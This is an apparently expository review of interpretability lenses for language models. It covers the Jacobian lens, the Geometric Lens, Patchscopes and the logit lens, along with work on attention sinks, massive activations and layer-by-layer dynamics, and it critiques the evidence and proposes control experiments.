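Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" in the hidden vectors changed the top prediction from "8" to "6". Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping that step's concept made the matching new answer the top prediction in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

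The "ant" direction might contain some of the "6" direction, in which case the swap would not be evidence of intermediate steps. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This fits a model that first computes the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

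A second control tests whether the lens's directions affect the answer more than other directions that represent the same concept. The researchers built a vector for each intermediate by averaging over prompts, without using the lens, and then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from influencing the lens directions in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

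The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across sixteen such question types on countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps failed most often when the original word appeared only weakly in the lens, as with numbers.

The lens sometimes shows a correct word that has no effect on the model's current task. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the top readings whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text. Swapping in "French" changed the language it named, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

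Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on the two-step prompts close to zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgments. So the directions carry only some kinds of computation. Most of what a hidden vector contains lies outside them, since the roughly 25 directions active at a typical position explained at most 10% of the variance.

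Because the lens comes from derivatives of the output, its directions are guaranteed to have some link to the model's words. The two-step prompts are more convincing because the swapped word was never part of the output. None of the other lenses here has causal support on this scale from its own developers' experiments, and the Geometric Lens has none so far. It produces a label, so there is no direction to swap. One could get a direction by differentiating the isolated run at h_k, then test whether moving along it changes the full model's answer.

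The Jacobian lens gives noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether those layers contain nothing to read or the lens misses what is there. The lens names only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" doesn't show how the items relate. Some readings from the middle layers make no sense to people. The main experiments use Claude models, whose weights are not public. The website Neuronpedia has readings for open models, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one.

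## What path does a token's hidden vector take through the layers?

Reading a hidden vector after every layer gives a sequence of words. Under the split into static flow and transport, the word should change only where the other tokens move the vector across a border between labels, and this should rarely happen in the late layers.

### What the decomposition predicts

The first half of the prediction follows from how Ma and Wolfinger define a label, so it would also be true of a network with random weights. The definition doesn't limit the number of changes. Every layer has a transport term for every token after the first, so in a 32-layer model the label could change 32 times.

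The second half is an empirical claim, and Ma and Wolfinger make it cautiously. They write that transport in the later layers "may not change the label", and they take this as a sign that the model is converging on its answer.

The way the lens works implies a more testable version of the prediction. If the label at layer k already equals the final answer, cutting the position off from the other tokens in all remaining layers leaves the answer unchanged. Experiments that remove attention from the late layers are therefore relevant to the prediction, provided that what remains is close to static flow.

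The most direct test would be to measure, over many prompts, how often the label changes at each layer. Ma and Wolfinger do not report this. They describe a few prompts in detail and give averages over 249 countries.

### One prompt in Phi-2

In the prompt about France, Patchscopes gives " Paris" from about layer 6, and the other two lenses give it from around layer 24 or 25 of 32. The Geometric Lens gives more words before reaching " Paris". It starts with " a" and " the", while " Paris" and "Paris" without the leading space rise in the ranking at a similar rate. Around layers 20 to 25, the version without the space ranks first, with a pronounced peak in probability that neither of the other lenses shows. Its rank then drops sharply, and " Paris" moves into first place.

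This last switch happens about three quarters of the way through the network. Since only transport can change a label, attention to the other tokens must still be affecting the outcome at that depth, even if it only replaces one spelling of a name with another. The seven or eight layers of transport after the switch do not change the label. The example fits the prediction if "late" means the last quarter of the network, but not if it means the second half.

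Ma and Wolfinger also drew the paths for all five positions in the prompt. The path for "The" is a single point, and the later paths pass through more and more cells, as expected, since later tokens have more context to displace them.

### Do facts come before grammar?

Ma and Wolfinger say that both spellings are factually correct, but only " Paris" is grammatically correct because a space has to follow "is". They conclude that the model first retrieves every factually correct candidate and only later selects the grammatical one. Ma adds that the switch between spellings does not occur for every combination of model and prompt.

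The start of the path doesn't fit this account well. The early readings, " a" and " the", are grammatical after "is" and have the leading space, but they have no factual content. The readings then change to the right name with the wrong spacing, and finally to the right name with the right spacing. If the readings follow the model's own progress, the model had the spacing right at the start and lost it in the middle.

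Alternatively, the lens itself may produce the unspaced word. Static flow removes the text that the later layers would use to detect that they are in the middle of a sentence. A vector could already contain everything the full model needs to write " Paris" and still produce "Paris" when run without that text.

Isolation does not favour unspaced tokens in general. The early labels " a" and " the" start with a space, as does " Paris", which the Geometric Lens ranks first at a middle layer in one of the paper's prompts with misleading context. But isolation could favour unspaced tokens under narrower conditions, for example once a name dominates the vector.

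One of the paper's own results suggests this. For the same vectors from layers 20 to 25, Patchscopes gives " Paris", with a leading space. It also runs the vector through the later layers of a model, presumably Phi-2 again, but inside a prompt about cats and numbers that doesn't mention France. So either the vectors already carry the information that a space is needed, or almost any surrounding text supplies it. Either way, the unspaced reading depends on the vector being run without surrounding text. The logit lens, which runs no further layers, doesn't show the peak either.

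Two controls would help to decide. The first uses sentences whose next word is not a fact, such as "She opened the door and walked". If an unspaced "out" also leads in the middle layers, the effect does not depend on retrieving facts. The second keeps the vectors from layers 20 to 25 but changes the self-weight from 1 to, say, 0.2. If "Paris" then loses its lead, the reading comes from the choice of baseline. For now, the evidence supports the weaker description that the vector contains the name between layers 20 and 25, and that the name appears without a space in an isolated continuation.

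### Averages over 249 countries

The larger test uses prompts of the form "The capital of [country] is". Words cannot be averaged, so Ma and Wolfinger replace each lens's top token with its position along the first principal component of Phi-2's token embeddings. Words such as " a", " the" and " called" lie near the top of this scale, and capitals such as " London", " Beijing" and " Vienna" lie near the bottom.

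The average Patchscopes reading settles around layer 18, much later than it does for France alone. The logit lens and the Geometric Lens both reach the final level only in the last several layers. The logit lens still fluctuates between layers 25 and 32, whereas the Geometric Lens remains steady once it reaches that level.

That flat final stretch is the best evidence in the paper for the prediction, but it is indirect. All capitals lie close together on the scale, so a label could change from one city to another, or from one spelling to another, and barely shift the curve. The comparison with the logit lens is also uneven, because later MLPs can change the logit lens's reading even when no new context arrives. If the average label settles only in the last several layers, transport must have kept changing labels until then for many countries. The averages suggest that label changes stop near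 the end, which is a narrower finding than if they were rare in the whole second half.

### Drawing the path in a plane

To show paths and cells together, Ma and Wolfinger built the Laguerre Autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses its input and a decoder that tries to restore it. Here the encoder E turns a final hidden vector h into two numbers, which are a point on the page, and the decoder D turns the point back into a full vector ĥ = D(E(h)). Training minimises

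φ_1 ‖h − ĥ‖² + φ_2 × cross-entropy(logits of ĥ, y)

where y is the token whose cell contains h. The first term asks the decoder to restore the vector. The second is the negative logarithm of the probability that ĥ gives to y, so it asks the restored vector to lie in the original cell. With the weights that they chose, φ_1 = 1 and φ_2 = 20, the second term costs 13.9 if ĥ gives y a probability of 0.5, and 2.1 if it gives 0.9.

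A vector from a middle layer runs through the remaining layers under static flow, and the encoder then places the result. Each dot on a Geometric Lens path therefore marks where the vector would end up under static flow alone, not its position at that layer.

The picture is a fitted approximation, because two numbers can't preserve the arrangement of vectors with 2,560 entries. The decoder in effect maps the page onto a curved sheet in the final space, so the page can show only the cells that this sheet crosses. Flat borders generally become curved lines, distances change, and cells that touch in the full space may be separated on the page. The loss pushes each vector toward its own cell but doesn't guarantee that it lands there. A new random start or a different choice of φ_2 would produce a different map.

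This limits the conclusions the drawings can support. Ma and Wolfinger observe that Patchscopes takes the shortest path and the Geometric Lens the most complex one, through the greatest number of regions. The number of different labels is a property of the readings that a plain list would also show, but the length of the drawn path is not a property of the readings. The line between two dots can cross cells that no hidden vector visited.

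An exact account is available without any training, although the paper does not give it. Let s_k be the final vector that static flow reaches from h_k. Then s_0 is the result for the token on its own, s_L is the model's real final vector, and

s_L = s_0 + (s_1 − s_0) + (s_2 − s_1) + … + (s_L − s_(L−1))

Each bracket is the effect of one layer's transport after the later layers have processed it under static flow. If a layer's transport term is zero, so is its bracket. The sum is exact even with normalisation and smooth activation functions, because the intermediate terms cancel. The raw transport terms cannot simply be added up at the end of the path, as the two-token example showed.

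The same method works for logits. Suppose that in the isolated run, the logit for " Paris" is 0.5 below the logit for "Paris" after layer 22 and 1.0 above it after layer 25. Transport in layers 23 to 25 then contributed 1.5 in favour of " Paris", and the brackets would show which of the three layers contributed most. A plot of these contributions for the 249 countries would test the prediction far better than the maps.

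### Does late attention still change the answer?

The idea that attention matters most in the early layers predates the Geometric Lens and gives *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) its title. More recent experiments suggest that it holds for some tasks but not others.

Arithmetic is a favourable case. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) tests three-digit addition in a 32-layer model, using only sums that the intact model gets right. It sets the attention output to zero at every position from layer s onward and leaves the MLPs and normalisation in place. Accuracy collapses when s is 16 or lower but stays essentially the same when s is 17 or higher. Swapping hidden vectors between different sums pointed to the same boundary.

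Once attention adds nothing at any position, only the MLPs change the last token's vector, which determines the prediction. The experiment therefore reads each vector with a self-weight of 0, the "no attention update" baseline from earlier. By that reading, the vector gives the right answer from layer 16 on, and half the network's attention layers don't change that answer.

The Geometric Lens could still give a different result because its self-weight of 1 would add the token's own value in full at every head of the last sixteen layers. Neither the real model nor the zeroed one does this. The difference could matter for heads that attend mostly to the start token. If that token's value is small, these heads add almost nothing, and their transport terms mainly cancel the static update, as explained earlier. In a *LayerCake* (2025) case study of a 32-layer model, the predicted word "Baseball"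 attended strongly to the start token in nearly all layers. Late attention could therefore be unimportant to the model while late transport, as Ma and Wolfinger define it, is still large enough to change labels. Repeating the addition test with self-weights of 1 instead of zeros would show whether the result differs for this task.

Copying is a less favourable case. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending to Their Context* (2026) finds that when a model has to repeat the name of a person or thing from its prompt, a highly specialised group of late layers copies the name. The model often fails to recover the name's exact tokens unless the context tokens have already attended to it. If the name reaches the current position only in those late layers, the label before them can contain it only as a guess, and late transport must change the label to the right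 answer.

The two results are compatible. In the addition task, the last position has to collect the digits before it can add them, and the remaining computation can happen there. In copying, the name can stay at its own position until the model uses it. The layer at which labels settle should therefore depend on the task, and prompts about capitals cannot establish a general rule.

### Average paths through GPT-2

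Other researchers have described how hidden vectors move without labelling the vectors. Their results separate different things, so they don't necessarily confirm static flow, even when they appear to.

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks and followed the hidden vector of each chunk's last token through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. They used 3,000 to 14,000 chunks at a time. The paths clustered around a common route. When the researchers kept only the 256 strongest of the 1,024 directions after each layer, the KL divergence from the true output was about a tenth of the divergence between unrelated prompts.

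They then approximated the step from one layer to any later one with a single linear map plus noise. The map takes the main directions of the cloud of vectors at the first layer, stretches each by the ratio of the cloud's spreads at the two layers, and rotates the result onto the main directions at the later layer. What the map misses looks Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a variance in each coordinate of about

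0.64 × e^(0.18 t)

where t is the later layer. This gives 5.5 at layer 12 and 48 at layer 24. The noise stands for whatever the map leaves out, since the real paths are deterministic.

The extrapolated clouds closely match the real ones, and a linear classifier told them apart only 46 to 61% of the time. Part of this match is guaranteed because the map copies the later cloud's main directions and spreads, measured from the origin, even if individual vectors land in the wrong place. The errors on individual vectors are a harder test. Their variance depends only on the layer of arrival, so extrapolating to a given layer from one layer earlier misses by about as much as extrapolating from ten layers earlier. This suggests that the map describes the cloud much better than it describes any single vector.

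The pattern depends on training. In an untrained GPT-2, the paths were nearly straight and parallel, and the noise did not follow the formula. When Sarfati and colleagues reset only layers 13 to 24, the vectors stopped near their positions at layer 12 and drifted around them. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern as the trained GPT-2. Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models did too, except that the map's errors were unexpectedly large in the last layer.

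None of this tests the prediction about labels. The average map comes from complete runs, so it combines static flow with the average effect of context. The last-layer anomaly isn't evidence against the prediction, because an MLP can move a vector a long way without changing its label.

### Another meaning of "transport"

*Activation Transport Operators* (Szablewski and Masiak, 2025) uses "transport" to mean movement from layer to layer at one token position, which is nearly the opposite of what Ma and Wolfinger mean by it.

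Their operator is an affine map, fitted by regression, that predicts the vector at one layer from the vector at the same position k layers earlier. They check the prediction along the directions of a sparse autoencoder, each of which stands for a feature. If the map predicts a feature's strength well, they say the network carried the feature linearly; otherwise, they say later layers synthesised it.

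Over short distances, many features had an R² above 0.95, meaning that the map explained more than 95% of the variation in their strength. The number of such features fell as the distance grew, and it was lower in later layers even over short distances. For layer 10, the estimated dimension of the linearly carried part fell from 2,198 at a distance of one layer to 1,291 at ten. At layer 21, however, average R² was lowest at a distance of ten layers and rose again beyond that, which Szablewski and Masiak cannot yet explain.

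They also replaced real vectors with predicted ones at five of 256 positions and measured how much the model's log-perplexity rose. For distances under five layers, the rise stayed below 1.2% of the rise caused by setting the vectors to zero. At ten layers, it reached 7.1%.

Later layers carry less forward linearly, but this is compatible with the idea that late transport is unimportant. A feature counts as synthesised whether an MLP computed it from the token's own vector or attention brought it from elsewhere. The MLP's computation is part of static flow and keeps the label, while what attention brings in can change it. Szablewski and Masiak tested only one model, and they note that maps restricted to one position may miss what attention routes between tokens.

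### Fitted splits that resemble static flow

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) uses a split closer to Ma and Wolfinger's. For each hidden vector, Yoo finds similar vectors at the same layer and fits a map that predicts each one's next-layer version from that vector alone. The map's output is the "tokenwise" part, and the residual is the difference between that output and the real next-layer vector. To test whether the residual matters, Yoo replaces the real vector with the tokenwise part, runs the remaining layers and measures the KL divergence from the original output.

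Larger approximation errors went with larger changes in the output. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Some correlation is expected, because a worse approximation of a vector usually changes the output more. The residuals were often larger in the intermediate layers, which would be consistent with the models taking in most of their context there.

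But this residual is not the transport term, and Yoo does not claim that it corresponds to attention. If context usually affects similar vectors in the same way, the fitted map includes that effect in the tokenwise part. Yoo finds a similar split in Mamba models, which have no attention, with a correlation of 0.87 in the larger of the two he tested.

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, vary only the last token's vector, as the Geometric Lens does, but they keep the other tokens in place and freeze their vectors. Around the path the last token's vector takes for a given prompt, they approximate each layer's response to a small push with a linear map between just 32 dimensions. They then predict how strongly a push at each layer will affect a final score for a concept such as toxicity. The average rank correlation between predicted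 and measured effects grew with model size. It was about 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.81 for the medium version and 0.995 for the large one.

These maps are accurate only near one path, so they are of little use for describing the large displacements that carry a vector from " a" to " Paris". They could still be useful near the end of the path, where a small change to the vector might determine whether it ends at "Paris" or " Paris". That would require the 32 dimensions to capture the difference between the two spellings, but Nettasinghe and Joseph chose their dimensions to capture concepts such as toxicity and sentiment.

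## How far can the context-free reading be trusted?

In the prompts about capitals, the model's final answer is right, so a lens that shows the right city early may only be predicting the output. Ma and Wolfinger therefore also tested prompts that lead the model to a wrong answer. The Geometric Lens often returns the right city on these prompts, which is their main quantitative evidence that its readings are useful. This result is weaker evidence that the readings are faithful, because the lens excludes the context that misleads the model.

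### The interference test

A typical prompt begins with the claim that Marseille and Lyon have swapped names in a fictional world, then continues with "The Louvre Museum is located in the city of". The swap doesn't involve Paris, so the answer is still "Paris", but the model outputs "Lyon". Ma and Wolfinger call this in-context interference. They had GPT-5.5 write 100 facts about each of Paris, London and Berlin, and put a swap of two other cities before every fact. Their example for London swaps Edinburgh and Manchester, and their example for Berlin swaps Hamburg and Frankfurt.

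Each lens's top token at layer 20 replaced the model's normal answer, which is its top token after the last layer. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | City | Normal answer | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Paris | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Phi-2 | London | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Phi-2 | Berlin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
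| Gemma-2-2B | Paris | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | London | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Berlin | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Paris | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | London | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Berlin | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Paris | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | London | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
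| Llama-3.1-8B | Berlin | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Averaged over the twelve rows, the Geometric Lens scores 0.38, Patchscopes 0.21, the logit lens 0.15 and the normal answer 0.04. The paper's summary slightly overstates the results. According to the summary, the Geometric Lens beats both rivals in every case, but it ties with Patchscopes for Paris on Gemma-2-9B. The summary also reports substantial improvements from all three lenses, but the logit lens does worse than the normal answer in two rows, and Patchscopes gains at most two prompts per city on Llama.

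### How much of the lead is real?

With 100 prompts, a score near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10. But all the lenses were tested on the same prompts, so a proper comparison of two lenses counts the prompts that each gets right and the other gets wrong. Ma and Wolfinger do not report these counts, but the totals limit what they can be. In five rows (Berlin on all four models and Paris on Gemma-2-2B), the lead over the next-best lens is statistically significant for any counts consistent with the totals.

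The other seven leads range from zero to nine prompts. On Phi-2, the lead is one prompt for Paris and six for London. A six-prompt lead would be significant under a sign test only if Patchscopes never succeeded where the Geometric Lens failed. The prompts may also not be fully independent, since several could concern the same landmark. The Geometric Lens's advantage is therefore clear for Berlin but inconsistent elsewhere.

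The choice of layer is a bigger worry. Ma and Wolfinger picked layer 20 because, in Phi-2, the Geometric Lens had tended to show factually correct tokens between layers 20 and 25. They used the same layer number in every model. Layer 20 is 63% of the way through Phi-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers, 77% through Gemma-2-2B, which has 26, and 48% through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

This choice probably favours the Geometric Lens. On the 249 prompts about countries, the average Patchscopes reading had settled on the final answer by about layer 18. If the same happens here, Patchscopes at layer 20 mostly repeats the model's wrong answer, and an earlier layer might do better. There is some evidence against this, but it comes from only three of the 300 prompts. Ma and Wolfinger followed one prompt per city through all the layers, and only the Geometric Lens gave the right city before giving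 the wrong one. A fairer comparison would choose the best layer for each lens on one set of prompts and score it on another. It would also try several Patchscopes prompts, since this test used only the default one, and include a trained lens such as the tuned lens.

### Did the model have the answer, or did the lens remove the distraction?

Ma and Wolfinger take the result as a sign that the lens reveals the model's true internal reasoning. In their view, the model represents "Paris" in its middle layers, and the misleading context overrides it in later layers.

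A simpler explanation is that the isolated run keeps the last token from attending to "Marseille" and "Lyon". If later layers would have copied one of those names into the answer, the lens removes that step. The late copying layers described in the previous section make this plausible. The logit lens and Patchscopes also cut the vector off from the original prompt, which could explain why they too usually beat the normal answer.

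On both accounts, the vector at layer 20 contains enough for the isolated run to produce "Paris". They differ on whether the model had already computed that answer by then. The vector might only encode that the city of the Louvre is needed, and the MLPs in the isolated run could then compute which city that is. In that case, the reading would show what the model would have output without the distraction, rather than an answer it had computed and later discarded.

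Selectively blocking attention would help to separate the two accounts. The model would run normally on the full prompt, except that from layer 20 onwards the last token could not attend to the first sentence, which contains the misleading names. A researcher can do this by setting the attention scores for those words to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the weights on the remaining tokens still add up to 1. The prompt's first token should stay available, because many heads put their spare attention there. If the final answer changes to "Paris" about as often as the Geometric Lens shows it, removing the distraction is enough to explain the score.

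A second run also blocks the rest of the prompt from layer 20 onwards, so that the last token can attend only to itself and the first token. This is necessary because the words after "Louvre Museum" have already attended to it and could pass the fact on. If "Paris" disappears, the last token was still receiving information from other tokens at that depth and did not yet have the answer. If "Paris" survives, the vector already contained either the city or something from which later layers could compute it, such as the landmark. Telling those two possibilities apart requires editing the vector. A control for the first run should block an equal number of irrelevant words, in case blocking any words disturbs the copying heads.

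The test could also include prompts where ignoring the context gives the wrong answer. If the first sentence says that Paris and Lyon have swapped names, the Louvre is now in "Lyon", and a lens that reports what the model would predict without the context should get this wrong. In the existing test, ignoring the first sentence is always the right strategy, so deleting that sentence from the prompt would probably score higher than any lens.

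A high score isn't the same as a faithful reading, either. If the vector at layer 20 already favours the wrong answer, "Lyon", a faithful lens should return "Lyon" and score zero. Patchscopes' low scores on Llama could mean that it misreads the vectors, or that it correctly reports the model's wrong answers.

### A capital is an easy guess

All 100 prompts in the Paris set have the same correct answer, and in the published example both swapped cities are French. The London and Berlin examples follow the same pattern. If all the prompts do, a lens that returned the country's capital regardless of the fact would score 1.00 throughout, so the vector at layer 20 may need to contain little more than "a city in France".

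*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a problem of this kind with Patchscopes. On a test called PersonaQA-Shuffled, with questions about attributes such as a person's favourite sport or game, Patchscopes scored up to 0.27. The evaluation inserted each hidden vector into every layer of the second model in turn, so Patchscopes had one chance per layer to produce the right answer. When the researchers gave a Llama 3 model the same number of chances but no hidden vectors, its scores were very similar. They conclude that Patchscopes may have succeeded on this test just because some answers are likely anyway, rather than by extracting knowledge from the vectors.

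The interference test allows the Geometric Lens only one answer per prompt, but the likely answer is still the correct one. Mixing countries within a prompt would separate the two. If the first sentence swaps Hamburg and Frankfurt and the second is about the Louvre, a guess based on the first sentence's country would be Berlin, while the fact points to Paris. Facts about Toulouse or Munich would also help, since guessing the capital would then be wrong.

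Another useful baseline, which needs no lens, is to take the model's final ranking and cross out the cities that the prompt mentions. In the Louvre example, the ranking starts with "Lyon", "Marse" (the beginning of "Marseille") and "Paris", so this leaves the right answer on top. It fails in the Downing Street example, where "London" ranks fifth, behind "Glasgow". Ma and Wolfinger do not report how often it works over all 300 prompts, so it's unclear how much the lens adds to what the final output already contains.

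### Attention sinks

A more basic objection is that the isolated run gives the current token a weight of 1 in every head of every remaining layer, which is far from how most heads normally behave. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it means, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the start token, and 80% of the heads give it an average weight of at least 0.3.

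If the start token gets 80% of the weight, at most 20% is left for the current token, so static flow gives the current token at least five times its average weight.

Barbero and colleagues examined one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head writes a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise. They call attending to the start token an approximate "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

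*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) puts this in a formula. If the first token's value is close to zero,

head's output ≈ (1 − weight on the first token) × average of the other tokens' values

where the average uses the remaining attention weights, rescaled to add up to 1. The first factor works like a volume control, and static flow turns it up to full in every head.

Running a token in isolation can change its label even when no other token has contributed anything. Suppose the current vector is (1.5, 0), where the two entries are the logits of tokens A and B, and only one attention head remains to be applied. The head gives the start token a weight of 0.9 and the current token 0.1. The start token's value is zero and the current token's is (0, 2). In the normal run, the update is (0, 0.2), so the vector ends at (1.5, 0.2) and the answer is A. In the isolated run,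 the current token gets all the weight and the update is (0, 2), so the vector ends at (1.5, 2) and the label is B. Formally, the difference is due to transport, but here transport only scales down the head's update.

The distortion also varies from head to head. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Static flow would therefore alter the layer 32 head much more than the layer 1 head, and a reading from layer 20 has to pass through layer 32.

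If sink heads are expendable, that supports giving them a self-weight of 0 in the Geometric Lens, because pruning a head sets its output to zero. The lens instead makes each head write the current token's value at full strength. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that many of the heads that specialise in attending to the start token are redundant, though removing the token itself can badly degrade a model that has learned to rely on it. The paper raises the question of whether these heads can safely be pruned.

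Sinks might also do more than absorb spare attention weight. *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews research on models that process both images and text, mentions a recent analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. In a text-only model, the first token can't encode information about the rest of the prompt, because its vector is the same in every prompt that starts with that token. It can add at most a fixed vector, but training has adjusted the later layers to that vector, and the isolated run leaves it out.

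### A token on its own can become a sink

The isolated state occurs in every prompt, since the first token attends only to itself, but tokens in that position behave differently from tokens elsewhere. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary develops "massive activations" when placed first, meaning that a few entries of the hidden vector become orders of magnitude larger than usual. The same tokens rarely develop them in other positions.

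The cause is the linear map that defines static flow. Attention applies the same value-output map to the first token in every prompt and so tends to push its vector towards one particular direction. An early MLP block then strongly amplifies whatever lies along that direction. Its output in the affected entries is approximately

λ (s · x)²

where x is the normalised vector, s the direction and λ a large constant. If the part of x along s doubles, the output quadruples. In Qwen3 8B this happens in the 7th of 36 layers, and MLP blocks in the last two layers cancel the huge values again. In between, those values dominate the vector's length, so normalisation shrinks everything else to almost nothing. In Llama 2 7B, the normalised copies of different tokens become nearly identical.

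Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, did the same thing to tokens in the middle of a text. They forced the 16th token of each 64-token sequence to attend only to itself, as static flow does, and let the other tokens attend normally. The share of heads in which that token received an average attention weight above 0.3 rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, from 0 to 51% in Qwen2 7B and from 0 to 47% in Pythia 1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. The isolated tokens also developed massive activations.

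The important factor seems to be that the attention output contains a single value vector instead of a mixture. Kiya and colleagues tested this with sequences that repeat one word, where the output is unmixed even though attention spreads over many positions. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position. The pattern held clearly in three of the five models and more weakly in the other two. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) offers a reason, which is that different vectors partly cancel when a head averages them. In a simplified model, the expected squared length of the output is proportional to the sum of the squared attention weights, which is 1 for a lone token but 0.2 for five tokens with equal weights.

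The consequences for the Geometric Lens depend on the layer. Kiya and colleagues forced self-attention in only three layers at a time. Forcing it in the first three layers produced 90 to 93% of the full effect, while forcing it in three layers in the middle or near the end produced almost none. A reading from one of the first layers therefore probably turns the vector into something like a sink before it reaches the output. A reading from layer 20 probably does not, although it isolates the token for more than three layers. Ma and Wolfinger did not compare lenses on any of the five models, so these results may not apply to the models they used.

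Late readings, such as those from layer 20, avoid the massive activations of early readings but put the later layers in an unfamiliar state. In a normal run, only the first token is sure to get a weight of 1 in every late head, and by then its normalised vector is nearly always the same. The lens sends an ordinary vector, which carries information from its context, through those heads at full weight, a combination that training almost never produces. Early readings, despite their massive activations, go through a state that also occurs at the start of a text in normal runs.

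Sinks are not inevitable, so the objection may weaken for other designs. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a Llama-style model in which a gate, computed from the current hidden vector, scales the attention output. Sinks and massive activations largely vanished, with little effect on how well the model predicted text. Another fix would undermine the theory behind the lens. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* describes a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the softmax denominator, so that all the weights in a head can approach zero. With a constant of 1, a lone token with score s would get the weight

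e^s / (1 + e^s)

which is 0.12 for a score of −2 and 0.88 for a score of 2. The weight now depends on the token's own vector, so attention to a single token is no longer linear, and the single-token theorem fails. Forcing the weight to 1 would also no longer match what the model does with a lone token.

### In defence of the model's own continuation

The Geometric Lens decodes a hidden vector using only the model's own computation. It has no trained decoder, which can learn to guess answers from its training text, and no Patchscopes prompt, which can suggest one. If "Paris" comes out, it must have come from the vector and the model's remaining layers, though it may still be a guess based on the country.

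The interference scores also suggest that the isolated run is not badly broken. On Phi-2, its top token is the right city in 56 of 100 prompts, while the normal run never ranks the right city first. That result would be unlikely if the unfamiliar state had scrambled the computation, so static flow must preserve much of what the vector contains.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any particular reading is reliable. On average, the lens misses the right city in 62% of the prompts, and Ma and Wolfinger don't say what it returned instead. The vector may have contained the wrong answers if they are mostly swapped cities, but if they are mostly unrelated words, the isolated run often fails. Ma and Wolfinger could publish this breakdown without new experiments.

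An easy way to test the objection about sinks is to repeat each reading while letting the isolated vector also attend to the first token, with that token's keys and values from the normal run, as in the second blocking run. Sink heads can then reduce their output again. In the example with the vector (1.5, 0), the weights return to 0.9 and 0.1, and the label changes from B back to A. If labels rarely change over a few thousand real prompts, sinks don't matter much in practice, but frequent changes would mean that the current labels depend heavily on having removed the sink. The modified lens's attention step would no longer be linear, since the weights would again depend on the vector, but this would be a small loss because normalisation has already broken exact linearity in real models.

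### What would validate a reading?

The label "Paris" is true by definition if it means only that the isolated run ends at "Paris". Any claim that the model is using "Paris" at that layer needs evidence from interventions, which Ma and Wolfinger say they have not yet done.

One such intervention starts from a vector that the lens labels "Paris". We find a small change that turns the label into "Rome", apply it at the same layer of the normal run, and let the model finish with its full context. The answer will probably still be "Lyon", so we measure whether the logit for "Rome" rises relative to the logit for "Paris". We compare the result with random changes of the same length, to account for the effect of any disturbance, and with changes derived from the logit lens, to see whether the isolated run adds anything. If the label has no connection to the normal computation, its changes should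 raise the relative logit no more than random ones do. The Jacobian lens has already passed a comparison of this kind, in which Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens's part of a concept and the remainder separately.

Two controls can also test the lens without any intervention. The first would use vectors from prompts that lack the relevant fact, such as "The building is located in the city of" after the same first sentence. If "Paris" is just as common there, the lens isn't reading the location of the Louvre. The second would shuffle each entry among many real vectors, as Finlayson and colleagues did in their work on basins, to show which words the isolated run tends to produce from vectors with no coherent content. Words that often appear in these shuffled readings should be trusted less in real ones.

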